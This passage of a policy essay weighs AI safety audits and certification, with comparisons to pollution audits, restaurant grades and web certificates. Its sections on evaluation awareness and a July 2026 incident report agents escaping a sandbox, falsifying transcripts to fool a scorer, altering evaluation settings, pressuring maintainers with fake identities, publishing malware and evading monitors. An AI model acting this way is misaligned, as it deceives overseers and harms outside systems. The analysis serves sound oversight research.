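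The Accord itself contains no deadlines, but the White House published some on 3 December after its AI task force met with the companies, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and will aim to hold a meeting of the independent board committee. There is no deadline for the audits themselves.

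The order of these dates is a little odd, because a company may hire its auditor a month before it has any minimum standards for the auditor to apply. A bigger problem is that a safeguard can be "operating as intended" without being good enough. If a developer designs a monitor to catch half of its agents' attempts to break out of a test environment, and the monitor catches half, the auditor can truthfully report that it is operating as intended. Under the third layer, nobody outside the company has to judge whether half is enough.

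Supporters see the Accord as evidence that the industry can govern itself. The signatories declared each company responsible for developing its technology safely and in a way that builds trust. Trump called the document "morally binding" and praised the companies' "self-policing", and the White House adviser David Sacks wrote that they were "accepting responsibility". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start".

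The Accord creates no legal duties, though it leaves room for later legislation. I would be wrong to dismiss it for that reason alone.

Before September, each developer decided for itself whether to let outsiders examine its controls. Six companies have now made the same public promise to allow this, with dates, and journalists can ask each of them on 1 January who its auditor is.

### Who counts as an independent auditor?

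Desai mainly criticises the Accord for not specifying who may carry out the assessments, what makes them independent or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could keep the same promise through audits of very different rigour. One might hire a firm that helped design the controls under review. Another might agree on a scope too narrow to cover the main risks, and customers could then mistake a limited finding for an endorsement of the whole system. Desai wants minimum qualifications for assessors, disclosure of commercial ties, independent reviews of audit quality and reports that state their limits.

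Schellman sells accredited AI assurance, so rules of this kind would favour it over newer competitors. The criticism is still fair, because the third layer uses the word "independent" without defining it. Desai also concedes that expensive audits could shut out small developers, and that neither accountants nor technical testers are automatically qualified to judge every part of an AI system.

Auditors may also grow too close to the staff they examine. In September, Amodei proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies. They would have as much access as the company's own risk teams and the right to publish their findings. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that these evaluators would get a desk, go for drinks with the staff and find it hard to criticise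 people who had become almost friends. The law professor Lilian Edwards called the arrangement a recipe for "cultural capture".

But Chiodo also argues that auditors need access to people above all, because a million documents are as useless to them as none. An auditor who talks to the staff every day will learn more but may also come to like them, which could bias the audit. Financial auditors face the same problem, and American rules address it partly by making the lead partner on an audit hand over after five years. AI developers could rotate their evaluators too, although there may not be enough qualified people, especially if, as Chiodo thinks, an audit team needs an expert to match each role on the development team.

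Amodei's plan would also let Anthropic remove security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary information from the published findings, but not findings that were merely unfavourable. Chiodo thinks that any such right defeats the purpose. That seems too strict, since a full description of how to make a model help with a biological weapon shouldn't be public. Edwards objects that the company would decide what counts as sensitive, and would have political and commercial reasons for its choices. This objection is harder to answer. A third party could settle disputed redactions, but it would be one more body to keep independent.

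The developer's freedom to choose its auditor may matter more than any of this. Suppose a model has a serious flaw that each qualified auditor has a 70% chance of finding. If a neutral body assigns one auditor, the model gets a clean report 30% of the time. If the developer can quietly commission three audits and show only the best, it gets at least one clean report about 66% of the time (1 − 0.7³), assuming the auditors' mistakes are unrelated. The chance of a false pass more than doubles even though every auditor is honest and equally skilled.

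### A clearinghouse that assigns the auditors

*We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), a Federation of American Scientists policy memo by Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh, proposes that Congress create a federal clearinghouse to accredit auditors and collect fees from developers who opt in. Its central idea is that the clearinghouse would also decide which auditor examines which developer. Auditors would then lose no business by being strict, because developers couldn't choose a different auditor for their next audit.

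Garcia and Siegel Singh argue that AI safety claims still depend on developers' own tests or on evaluators the developers select, though nobody would rely on a carmaker's word about crash safety or let a drug company approve its own medicine. They prefer private auditors under federal oversight to direct government testing, partly because recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence of federal agencies.

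Their comparisons support outside checks better than they support assigning auditors to companies. American carmakers certify that their own cars meet federal safety standards, and the cars also receive independent crash ratings. Public companies choose and pay their own financial auditors, although a separate board inspects the auditors' work. The trial in Gujarat is stronger evidence for assignment because it took the choice of auditor away from the firms.

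The opt-in fee is the weaker part of the plan because a developer with something to hide could decline to join. Its absence would protect buyers only if they noticed, or if large customers refused to deal with companies outside the scheme.

### State laws, and whether a certificate should protect against lawsuits

Three American states passed laws on outside AI audits in 2026, as Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* describes:

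| State | What the law does |
|---|---|
| Illinois (SB 315) | Requires developers of frontier models, the most capable ones, to commission independent audits every year, and sets rules on auditors' access and on publishing the results |
| California (SB 813) | Tells a state agency to convene working groups on standards for auditors |
| California (AB 1405) | Creates a register of AI auditors and forbids anyone else to offer or conduct AI audits |
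| Virginia (HB 797) | Tells a legislative commission to study the licensing of auditors and recommend a law |

The Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group that advised lawmakers on some of these measures, compares AI auditors to the accounting firms that check companies' books. It argues that those firms risk their reputation whenever they sign off on accounts, and that Arthur Andersen collapsed after approving those of the fraudulent energy company Enron. But the example also weakens the argument, because Andersen collapsed only after Enron's investors had lost their money, and the risk of ruin hadn't been enough to make it careful.

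Illinois goes further than the Accord by requiring audits and setting rules for publishing them. California's register may help customers avoid auditors who don't exist, like the accounting firms that the SEC's fake advisers claimed to have hired. But customers may mistake registration for the state's approval, and registered auditors aren't necessarily competent.

An early version of SB 813 would have given developers with a certificate from a state-approved body a defence against lawsuits over injuries and property damage. The Transparency Coalition's account of the final law does not mention this protection.

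Legal protection for certified developers would give them a reason to join a voluntary scheme. It would also give careful developers a definite standard to meet, since they can't know in advance what a jury will consider reasonable care. But the protection is worth most to the developers who expect the most lawsuits. Complete protection could save a developer that expects $100 million in claims a hundred times as much as it could save one that expects $1 million. The least safe developers would therefore be the most eager to apply (adverse selection), and if the certifier wrongly certified one, its victims would lose compensation. Lawmakers could reduce both problems by withdrawing the protection from any developer that hid information from its certifier.

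### Proposals for national rules and an industry body

Congress has also been considering national rules. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft from June 2026, includes a part on transparency, independent verification and whistleblower protection. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan proposal, would require frontier developers to include outside evaluators in their development process. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that OpenAI supports the proposal.

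In July, Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, proposed a different arrangement in which a US-led standards body, modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), would test the most capable models in a way that is "dynamic, adaptable, and rigorous". By September, leaders from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing an industry body to test models before release. Elon Musk suggested instead that rival companies, including Chinese ones, test each other's models.

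FINRA is a private organisation that the brokerage industry pays for and the SEC supervises. It writes rules for brokers, inspects them and can fine or expel them. This model suits a fast-moving field because such a body can hire specialists and change its tests without waiting for a new law. But brokers take FINRA seriously because nearly all who deal with the public must belong to it. An AI body that developers could leave after a bad result would lack that power. Musk's idea would supply plenty of expertise, and rivals have good reason to find faults, but they also have reason to exaggerate them and to learn each other's secrets.

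### Britain started with the assessors

The UK government's 2025 roadmap planned to start with individual assessors rather than whole firms. It proposed a voluntary code of ethics and a description of the skills assessors need, which could later become the basis for professional certification. It didn't propose a certificate for AI systems.

This order makes some sense. Test methods for AI go out of date quickly, so a certificate that specifies today's methods may soon be worth little, whereas a competent assessor can learn new ones. But buyers get no help in the meantime, and people can easily sign a code of ethics without following it if nobody enforces it.

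The government's motives were partly economic. It counted more than 524 companies in the British AI assurance market, which was worth about £1.01 billion to the economy in 2024. It thought this could grow by about 30% a year, to more than £18.8 billion by 2035. A larger industry would ease the shortage of auditors. But sales don't show whether assurance finds unsafe systems, and in the market for web seals, the more lenient programme survived.

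### What outside assessment needs in order to work

The Center for Democracy and Technology, an American civil-liberties group, supports outside assessment in principle. Its *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) argues that outsiders have fewer conflicts of interest than a developer's own staff and bring a wider range of expertise. The paper also warns that evaluations often fail to measure what assessors want to measure, and that it is hard to predict how people will use or misuse an AI system.

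A badly designed assessment system could protect AI companies more than the public, according to the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026). Its example is a 2021 New York City law that requires audits of AI hiring tools but seems too narrow to have changed employers' behaviour much. These audits compare how often a tool selects candidates of different sexes, races and ethnicities. A tool that picked candidates at random would get excellent results, and an employer could advertise it as independently audited even though it is useless for finding good staff.

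Miranda Bogen, who directs the group's AI governance lab, told Rubio-Licht that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior" without standards for measurement, ways to tell affected outsiders when a system fails a check, a duty to fix what the assessors find, and a clear division of responsibilities. Without these measures, Bogen said, an assessment could become a box-ticking exercise.

The Accord meets some of these conditions on paper. It divides responsibilities among the internal team, the outside auditor and the board, and it commits the company to fixing problems. The companies have also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. But the auditor reports to the board, and none of the four layers requires the auditor to warn customers or the government about a failed check. If a board released a model over its auditor's objections, the public might never learn about them.

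## Could an unsafe or deceptive model still earn a certificate?

A competent, independent assessor who publishes every result can still certify an unsafe model, because accurate test results may not predict how the model will behave in later use. The tests may miss rare failures, the product may change after certification, or the model may behave differently during testing because it recognises that it is being tested.

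### What a thousand clean tests can show

Suppose a certifier sends the retailer's refund agent 1,000 test emails and the agent handles every one safely. If the agent fails on a share *p* of all emails, its chance of passing every test is (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰. This chance is 5% when *p* is about 0.3%, and lower when *p* is higher, so statisticians call 0.3% the 95% upper bound on the failure rate. With no failures in *n* tests, the bound is about 3/*n*.

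An agent that failed at that rate would mishandle about 30,000 of the next ten million emails. The real number may be far lower, or even zero, but the retailer can't determine it from a clean result.

| True failure rate | Chance of passing all 1,000 tests | Failures in ten million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | About 1 in 23,000 | 100,000 |
| 3 in 1,000 | 5% | 30,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 37% | 10,000 |
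| 1 in 10,000 | 90% | 1,000 |

So the tests reliably exclude agents that fail often but rarely catch ones that fail once in 10,000 emails. Whether that is good enough depends on the failure. The retailer could probably absorb 1,000 wrong refunds, but 1,000 leaks of customers' emails would be more serious. To bring the bound down to one failure in a million, the certifier would need three million clean tests. Software could run and grade that many, but somebody would have to make sure they resembled real emails.

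The 3/*n* rule assumes that the tests are independent and representative. A certifier who writes 50 scenarios and rewords each one 20 times has closer to 50 independent tests than 1,000, and the bound for 50 tests is about 6%. Attack tests are also unrepresentative because they are deliberately harder than ordinary emails, so an agent that passes them may do better in normal use than the bound suggests. But a fraudster who finds a wording that reliably triggers a refund can send it repeatedly, so a weakness that almost no honest customer would ever hit could cause most of the losses.

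### The agent on sale may not be the one that passed

A new model version, a new tool or a few new lines of instructions can change how an agent behaves. OpenAI measured one such effect after an incident in July 2026 in which its agents broke out of a test environment. In preliminary experiments, a model's rate of attacks on systems outside its assigned task could fall by more than 99% when it ran with the instructions and supporting software of Codex, OpenAI's coding product, instead of OpenAI's lighter research set-up. A vendor that builds on the same model with its own instructions therefore can't assume that its agent will be as safe as Codex.

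A model's risk also depends on its permissions. Brinsa (2026), in *Safe, as They See It*, compares an assistant that drafts emails for a person to review with an agent that can send them, open attachments and carry out instructions on connected systems. Both may use the same model, but a single approval for both would hide the decision that created the risk, which was to give the agent more permissions. Like Hsu and colleagues, Brinsa would therefore tie approval to a specific deployment.

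Even a careful list of forbidden actions can have gaps. Brinsa describes a case in which Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent and perform example tasks on random web pages. Its instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything or submitting anything destructive, but they didn't prohibit submitting forms. On a page about an unsolved killing, it sent the Philadelphia police a false tip claiming to have seen someone near the scene. A spam filter caught the tip. A tester who worked from the same list might have recorded no violation.

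### Models can often tell a test from real use

Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested, can distort results in either direction. A model might behave well because it detects the test, or take more risks because it treats a simulation as having no consequences.

Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, measured this ability in 12 models. The team, which included researchers from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), collected 746 records of AI systems at work, 413 from evaluations and 333 from real use. Each model read the records and answered up to five questions about each one, such as whether the exchange served a practical need or assessed the model. A record's score was the share of answers that pointed to a test.

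The researchers then calculated how often a model would give a randomly chosen test a higher score than a randomly chosen piece of real use. Guessing would produce 50%. The results ranged from 76% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 to 89% for Claude Opus 4.6. The newest model from each company did best, with OpenAI's improving from 78% to 83% and Google's from 76% to 87%. Newer models have since replaced all of these, and if the trend has continued, they are even better at spotting tests.

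These figures may overstate how well models can tell tests from real use. The test records contained many short exam-style questions, while the real ones leaned towards coding sessions, so a model could have scored well partly by telling exams from programming. The results also depended on who wrote the record, as every model that judged Claude Opus 4.5's conversations rated them more like real use. Li and colleagues developed a partial correction for this, but the figures above don't include it.

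A model that can recognise a test may also not act on that knowledge. The researchers asked the models outright whether they were being tested, and a model that answers correctly may never consider the question while it works. Other evaluators read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before acting, and count how often it mentions being tested. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's 2025 report on Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which this rate rose from 20% to 80% during training. Such a count is a minimum, because a model can recognise a test without writing that it has.

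An agent that recognises tests could earn a certificate despite failing often in real use. Suppose it fails on 1 in 100 real emails, but recognises 90% of tests and handles those perfectly. It then fails only 1 test in 1,000, so it has a 37% chance of passing all 1,000 tests, compared with 1 in 23,000 if it recognised none. If it passed, the 3/*n* bound would suggest at most 30,000 failures in ten million uses, but about 100,000 would occur. More tests of the same kind would eventually expose some failures, but the measured failure rate would still be about a tenth of the real one.

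Researchers with access to a model's internals can check whether it behaves better because it recognises a test. They suppress the network activity associated with that recognition, then repeat the test and see whether the model behaves worse. Li and colleagues cite several studies, including Anthropic's 2026 report on Claude Opus 4.7, in which altering this activity changed safety-relevant behaviour. In those models, at least, recognising the test affected the results an assessor would have relied on.

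Evaluators can also make tests more realistic. In 2025, Williams and colleagues at OpenAI proposed taking a real conversation, removing the last reply and having another model write a new one. Li and colleagues found that the earlier model's style still affected how test-like the conversation looked, even after they had replaced the last nine messages. A test built from real conversations can therefore still differ from real use, though this doesn't prove that models recognize they are being tested.

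Brinsa recounts a disagreement between AISI and Anthropic over how much recognition matters in a serious case. In July 2026, AISI ran a cybersecurity test with internet access switched on and the usual safeguards off. Claude Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and created fake identities to put pressure on its maintainers, who refused. When the two organisations later replayed the situation, Mythos 5 started the attack 83% of the time, and Anthropic's newer models did so between 0% and 13% of the time.

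Anthropic doubts that awareness of being tested explains the difference. AISI is unsure whether the newer models are better aligned or just more aware of being tested, since they mention being evaluated far more often in its tests. Repeating the replay with that awareness suppressed would help settle this. Without such a result, a certifier couldn't safely treat the whole drop from 83% as an improvement in the models.

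### How agents tried to beat a test in July 2026

In the July incident, OpenAI was testing how well agents could exploit flaws in software. The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model has solved, according to OpenAI. Some are unintentionally impossible because the flaw can't be exploited. The agents were supposed to work alone and without internet access. Instead, about 1,200 of them found a way to leave each other messages, and about 700 joined an attack on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. The unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed.

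The agents seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scoring program worked, not to steal answers, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI gave METR, which evaluates AI models, more than a thousand full transcripts.

To show that it had solved a task, an agent had to submit a secret code, and within hours some agents had worked out how the test generated these codes. But their written reasoning shows that they expected the scorer to read their transcripts and disqualify any agent that had obtained a code improperly. Hundreds of agents looked for ways to fool or alter this check, including by falsifying their own transcripts. METR found small falsified passages in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated.

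As far as METR knows, OpenAI had never built the check. The agents could have submitted the codes and received passing scores on tasks that nobody can solve. ExploitGym measures hacking skill, but a safety test with an equally weak scorer could pass an unsafe agent.

OpenAI describes the motive differently, as an attempt to find the solutions online. It also reports that none of the falsification it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors read, and that it found little evidence of attempts to deceive human reviewers.

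On 19 July, agents in separate test runs gained high-level access to OpenAI's research computers, in one case using keys and code left over from the earlier activity. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (November 2026) quotes OpenAI's statement that five agents changed evaluation settings and retrieved private grading code. Agents with enough access of that kind could decide the results of their own tests.

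The incident doesn't show how often a commercial agent would do the same. The agents ran without the safeguards that customers get, and most of the activity came from an experimental model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent and never meant to release. The incident is better evidence about testing, because broken tasks led agents to look for other ways to score, and training had already rewarded some of them for finding one. In an example from OpenAI, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It broke into where the original was stored, submitted an exact copy and earned a reward.

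### OpenAI withheld a model after testing it

Tests can also stop a release. In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the planned October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that the model was worse than its predecessor in two ways. It wasn't always honest about what it had and hadn't done, and it continued tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools even when that might be unsafe (Zeff, 2026, *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*).

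This is good evidence that tests can detect deception before a model reaches customers, even though models often recognise tests. The decision also required a sacrifice, because GPT-6.1 Astra was better than earlier models at finishing difficult tasks without help. The case also illustrates the problem with updates, since a certificate for the previous version would have been no guide to a successor that was more capable and less honest.

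But we can't tell from one cancelled launch how many unsafe models pass, and some have. In the worst case Anthropic disclosed in 2026, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in the main public library of Python software during a cybersecurity test. Fifteen outside computers installed it, and the model used leaked credentials from one of them to get into a security company's live database. According to Brinsa, Anthropic wrote, "Our pre-release auditing did not warn us."

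### What monitoring, retests and incident reports leave uncovered

Monitoring an agent in use helps catch rare failures, because real use supplies far more cases than any test. If the refund agent fails once in 10,000 emails, 1,000 tests will probably miss the problem, but 100,000 monitored emails will contain about ten failures. A monitor can also block some actions before they do harm. Codex has an optional mode in which a second model reviews risky actions before they run. When OpenAI tested this reviewer on transcripts from the July incident, the reviewer flagged most of the dangerous actions.

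But an alarm is useful only if somebody acts on it. On 27 June, a security tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity on its research network. Staff traced the activity to an earlier ExploitGym run in which agents were using an improvised message board, and advised that there was no need to stop the run. The alarm itself had worked as intended, and whether alarms work is roughly what auditors under the White House Accord have to assess.

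Some monitors also depend on the model's written reasoning, which may become less informative. According to eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra*, this OpenAI model is more likely than its predecessor to respect safety restrictions, but it is also better at controlling what appears in its reasoning and can sometimes evade monitors under adversarial conditions. Customers are a weak backup to monitors, because people start out slightly less vigilant towards a certified system.

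Retesting after every change, or every quarter as AIUC-1 requires, can catch a decline like GPT-6.1 Astra's, but it helps less with rare failures. If a vendor runs 1,000 clean tests on each of twelve monthly versions, it can't count them as 12,000 tests of one agent unless the updates made little difference. Otherwise, the upper bound on each version's failure rate stays at 0.3%. A model that recognised the first test will probably recognise the retest too. And if a customer connects the agent to a new database, the certifier may never hear about it.

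Access to a model's internals is the most direct way to deal with evaluation awareness, but the developers of the leading models decide who gets it. Outsiders can't count on even ordinary access before a launch. The Financial Times reported in September that Anthropic had released Claude Mythos 5.1 without first giving AISI access, the first time it had left the institute out of a frontier release. Brinsa notes that Anthropic hasn't explained why. Even with internal access, suppressing one pattern of activity in the model may leave others that serve the same purpose, or disturb behaviour unrelated to tests.

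Incident reports can reveal failures that other safeguards missed. In August, AISI told OpenAI that models had gone beyond the scope of its July test. OpenAI says two of the 19 events AISI identified involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The Decoder reports that METR wants AI companies to log such incidents systematically and have independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the company's own investigation. However, incident reports come too late to protect the first victims, and they can't cover failures that nobody noticed.

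A company's first explanation may also be wrong. In July, Anthropic attributed several break-ins to its models' belief that they were in a simulation. In September, it concluded that it had relied too heavily on the models' stated beliefs, and that the models had explained away considerable evidence that the internet was real. Outside investigators can correct such mistakes, but they usually need the company's invitation. METR took no payment from OpenAI, though it used about $400,000 of free computing credits. It stands by its conclusions but admits that, while drafting and editing, it was aware that it might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future.

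How a certifier responds to a reported problem also matters. If a certified agent leaks one retailer's emails and the certificate stays valid until the next quarterly test, other retailers will keep relying on that certificate. OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks after the July incident while it tightened its controls. A certifier could likewise suspend a certificate until someone finds out whether other customers' agents have the same fault.

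## Have any marks reduced harm, and what set those schemes apart?

Few certification schemes have measured whether they reduce harm, though retests and suspensions ought to keep unsafe products away from customers. One exception is a system for auditing factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, where researchers compared the pollution that auditors reported with the factories' actual pollution.

### Auditors became more honest when factories stopped choosing them

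Since 1996, Gujarat has required plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly audit by a private firm. Auditors visit three times a year and measure pollutants in the plant's waste water and chimney gases. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, just as companies chose and paid TRUSTe for its seals. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average, but a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so some auditors were probably skipping measurements.

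Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state regulator to change the rules for a random half of 473 plants:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees.
3. Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. The researchers call these visits back-checks.
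4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Under the old rules, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for particles in chimney gases. When the colleges repeated the measurements, 59% of the readings were over the limit. Most of the auditors' figures were just below it, so the plants passed without looking suspiciously clean.

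Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit under the old rules and about 5% under the new ones. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once, and they too reported more pollution at the plants with the new rules, so the improvement didn't come only from better firms volunteering.

These figures give a rough false-pass rate, the share of readings actually over the limit that auditors passed. It fell from about two-thirds under the old rules, when about 44% of readings were over the limit, to about one in seven under the new rules, when about 38% were. In the earlier example with wary buyers, a change of that size would cut the share of people fooled from 36% to 16%. Without badges the share would be 20%, so the mark would go from doing harm to preventing it.

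Pollution fell too, by 0.21 standard deviations on average compared with plants under the old rules. Nearly all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit barely changed. This is probably because the regulator acted mainly against extreme violations. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in over 70% of cases where it found a plant at more than ten times the limit, but in under 10% of cases where a plant was over the limit but below 1.5 times it. Honest audits reduced harm because the regulator could use them to punish plants, without the public having to notice anything.

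The experiment can't show which of the four changes mattered most, because every plant in the treatment group got all of them. Accuracy pay may have helped, since reported pollution jumped at those plants when the bonus began but not elsewhere. The experiment also lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues acknowledge that the colleges might eventually collude with auditors. About three in ten plants submitted no audit, even though the law required one, and a voluntary scheme would probably lose more of the plants that most need inspection.

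Back-checks could work well for AI agents because a second assessor could test exactly the same version of an agent, whereas emissions change from day to day. That would expose an assessor who lied or skipped tests, but not an agent that recognised both times that it was being tested and behaved well.

### Restaurant grades and a salmonella outbreak

For many years, the best-known evidence that a public mark could protect people came from restaurants. Los Angeles County introduced hygiene grade cards in January 1998. In 2003, the economists Ginger Zhe Jin and Phillip Leslie reported that after the cards appeared, hospital admissions for food-borne illness fell by about 20% compared with the rest of California, inspection scores rose, and diners paid more attention to hygiene.

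Nearly 30 jurisdictions, from New York City to South Korea, have since adopted restaurant grades. Officials and commentators cited the illness finding in 61% of the debates that Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019) identified. Their paper, *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, argues that the finding was mistaken.

In the years before restaurant grading began, Southern California had one of the largest salmonella outbreaks in the state's history, apparently caused mainly by contaminated eggs from a single large ranch. Egg producers responded with stricter safety measures, such as testing and vaccination, and illness was already falling across the region when grading started. In 1998, reported salmonella cases fell by 20% in Los Angeles and by 41% in Orange County, which did not grade restaurants.

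Ho and colleagues then applied the original method to the other southern counties, as if those had introduced grades in 1998. None had, but the researchers still found an "effect" about as large as the one in Los Angeles. When they compared Los Angeles with these counties and corrected an omission in the statistical model, the Los Angeles effect disappeared.

Jin and Leslie (2019) replied that the decline was still pronounced compared with central and northern California, though not compared with the rest of southern California, and suggested that the Los Angeles policy might have had benefits beyond the county. *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness*, a rejoinder, argues that their data begin in 1995 and so miss the outbreak's peak. Adding two earlier years removes the evidence of an effect. The spillover explanation also seems strained, because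 the grades would have had to work about twice as well in Orange County as in the county that introduced them.

Grades may still prevent illness. A few outbreaks account for most hospital admissions, and Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader concede in an earlier summary that sounder methods could miss even a substantial benefit. They also didn't re-examine the findings about inspection scores and diners. The grades may well have made kitchens cleaner, but nobody has shown that fewer people fell ill as a result.

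Higher scores can also come from more lenient inspectors. NBC 7 San Diego found that 99.2% of inspections in San Diego County scored 90 or above, compared with 64% in the city of San Francisco. The two places score inspections differently, so these figures aren't a fair comparison of their restaurants. But a mark that almost every restaurant gets can't help diners choose between restaurants.

Low marks seem to be more useful. *Digitizing Disclosure* reports that when the review site Yelp began to show San Francisco's hygiene scores, purchase intentions for low-scoring restaurants fell by 12% relative to the others. Adding an explicit alert to the pages of the worst restaurants cut purchase intentions by a further 9%, and restaurants that had received an alert became less likely to earn a second one. The study didn't measure illness.

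A missing grade is harder to interpret when display is voluntary. *Incomplete Disclosure* found that the better A-grade restaurants tended not to display their grades, while weaker As and stronger Bs displayed theirs to stand out. A restaurant with no grade on display could therefore have been excellent or dirty.

### How browsers discipline certificate issuers

Website certificates, unlike restaurant grades, have a way to remove the certifier. In 2011 attackers broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, and issued themselves a certificate for Google's sites. Browser makers stopped trusting DigiNotar, and Google engineers later designed Certificate Transparency to make false certificates easier to find.

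A certificate authority now submits each new certificate to public logs that nobody can secretly edit. Each log returns a signed timestamp. Chrome rejects certificates that lack these timestamps, so an authority can't hide a certificate and still have it work in Chrome. A bank can watch the logs for certificates in its name that it never requested, and researchers can search them for certificates that break the industry's rules.

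Browser makers can then act on what people find. Google announced on 27 June 2024 that Chrome would stop trusting new certificates from Entrust, one of the oldest certificate authorities. Blocking began on 12 November, according to Google's *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2024). Chrome used log timestamps to tell old certificates from new ones, so existing sites kept working while their owners found another supplier.

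In May 2025 Google announced the same penalty for Chunghwa Telecom in Taiwan and Netlock in Hungary. According to Google's *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2025), a certificate authority must provide Chrome users with more value than risk to keep its place. Google can therefore remove an issuer without showing that a certificate harmed anyone.

This threat is much more serious than any TRUSTe faced, because few websites will pay for a certificate that Chrome rejects. But it works slowly. *Entrust in Trouble* (Ristić, 2024) traces Entrust's persistent problems back to 2020, four years before its removal. The threat also doesn't deter every authority. Unmitigated Risk's *Déjà Vu in the WebPKI* treats the 2025 removals as another instance of a familiar failure.

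Authorities are also having to renew certificates more often. In April 2025 their industry forum voted to cut the maximum lifetime from 398 days to 47 by March 2029, according to The Machine Herald (2026), an AI-written news site that cites The Register. The first step, to 200 days, took effect in March 2026. With shorter lifetimes, a certificate issued by mistake or obtained by fraud will expire sooner even if nobody notices the problem.

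None of these measures affects a phishing site that controls its own address, and nobody has run an experiment to measure how many attacks they prevent. The evidence for the measures is that the logs make bad certificates visible and that browser makers have repeatedly removed their issuers.

### Labels for connected devices

Singapore has gone further than most countries in labelling devices such as routers and cameras. Its Cybersecurity Labelling Scheme, launched in 2020, has several levels, the first of which requires basics such as a unique default password, software updates and a process for handling newly found weaknesses. By mid-February 2026, 870 products had earned a label, according to *Government to Raise Cybersecurity Labelling Requirements for Residential Routers (Factsheet)* (2026), from Singapore's digital ministry, MDDI.

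The scheme is compulsory for home routers, which must meet Level 1 before anyone can sell them. The requirement rises to Level 2 by the end of 2027, according to CAICT (2026), a Chinese research institute. The law firm Rajah & Tann Asia (2026) notes that the government is considering Level 2 for internet-connected cameras as well. Shoppers can look up each label's issue and expiry dates on a public list, the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Cybersecurity Labelling Scheme for IoT*. The labels shown there last three years, but a device's weaknesses may emerge much sooner.

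The United States has made much less progress. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) set up the voluntary Cyber Trust Mark in March 2024 and chose the testing company UL Solutions to lead it. In June 2025 the FCC paused the programme over UL's ties to China, and UL stepped down that December, according to Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Looking for New Cyber Trust Mark Administrator* (2026). Nextgov/FCW's *UL Solutions withdraws as lead admin for FCC cyber label program* (2026) reported that Anne Neuberger, a former White House cybersecurity official, had argued that the FCC could simply require UL to test outside China.

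In April 2026, more than two years after the programme began, the FCC picked the ioXt Alliance as the new lead administrator but still had to finalise how the mark would work (FCC, *Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau Selects ioXt Alliance*, 2026). A certifier needs to be independent of foreign governments as well as of its clients, but insisting on this delayed any protection the mark might have offered.

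Neither scheme has published evidence that it reduces hacking. Singapore judges its scheme by the number of labelled products, whether they move up to higher levels, and whether consumers know about the label, according to Cybersecurity Magazine. These measures track whether manufacturers are taking part and perhaps improving. To measure harm, the government could compare how often attackers take over Level 1 and Level 2 routers, though more careful people may buy the better routers, which would skew the results. The move to Level 2 will allow a better test because every new router will have to comply, whoever buys it.

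### What each feature changes, and what it costs

The schemes with the best records did more than issue a mark. Five features could make a certificate more useful, and each affects a different part of the break-even model. In that model, *b* is the false-pass rate and *f2* is the share of people that a deceiver without a badge fools.

| Feature | What it changes | Evidence | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
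| Independent payment and back-checks | Lowers *b* | A randomised experiment, which tested them together | Extra assessments and a central fund |
| Compulsory display | Lowers *f2* by giving a missing mark a clear meaning | Observational studies of restaurants, with the effect on illness in dispute | Every maker needs an assessment |
| Live look-up and revocation | Shortens the life of a false pass | Long use on the web, but no experiment on harm | A reliable register and a fair way to appeal |
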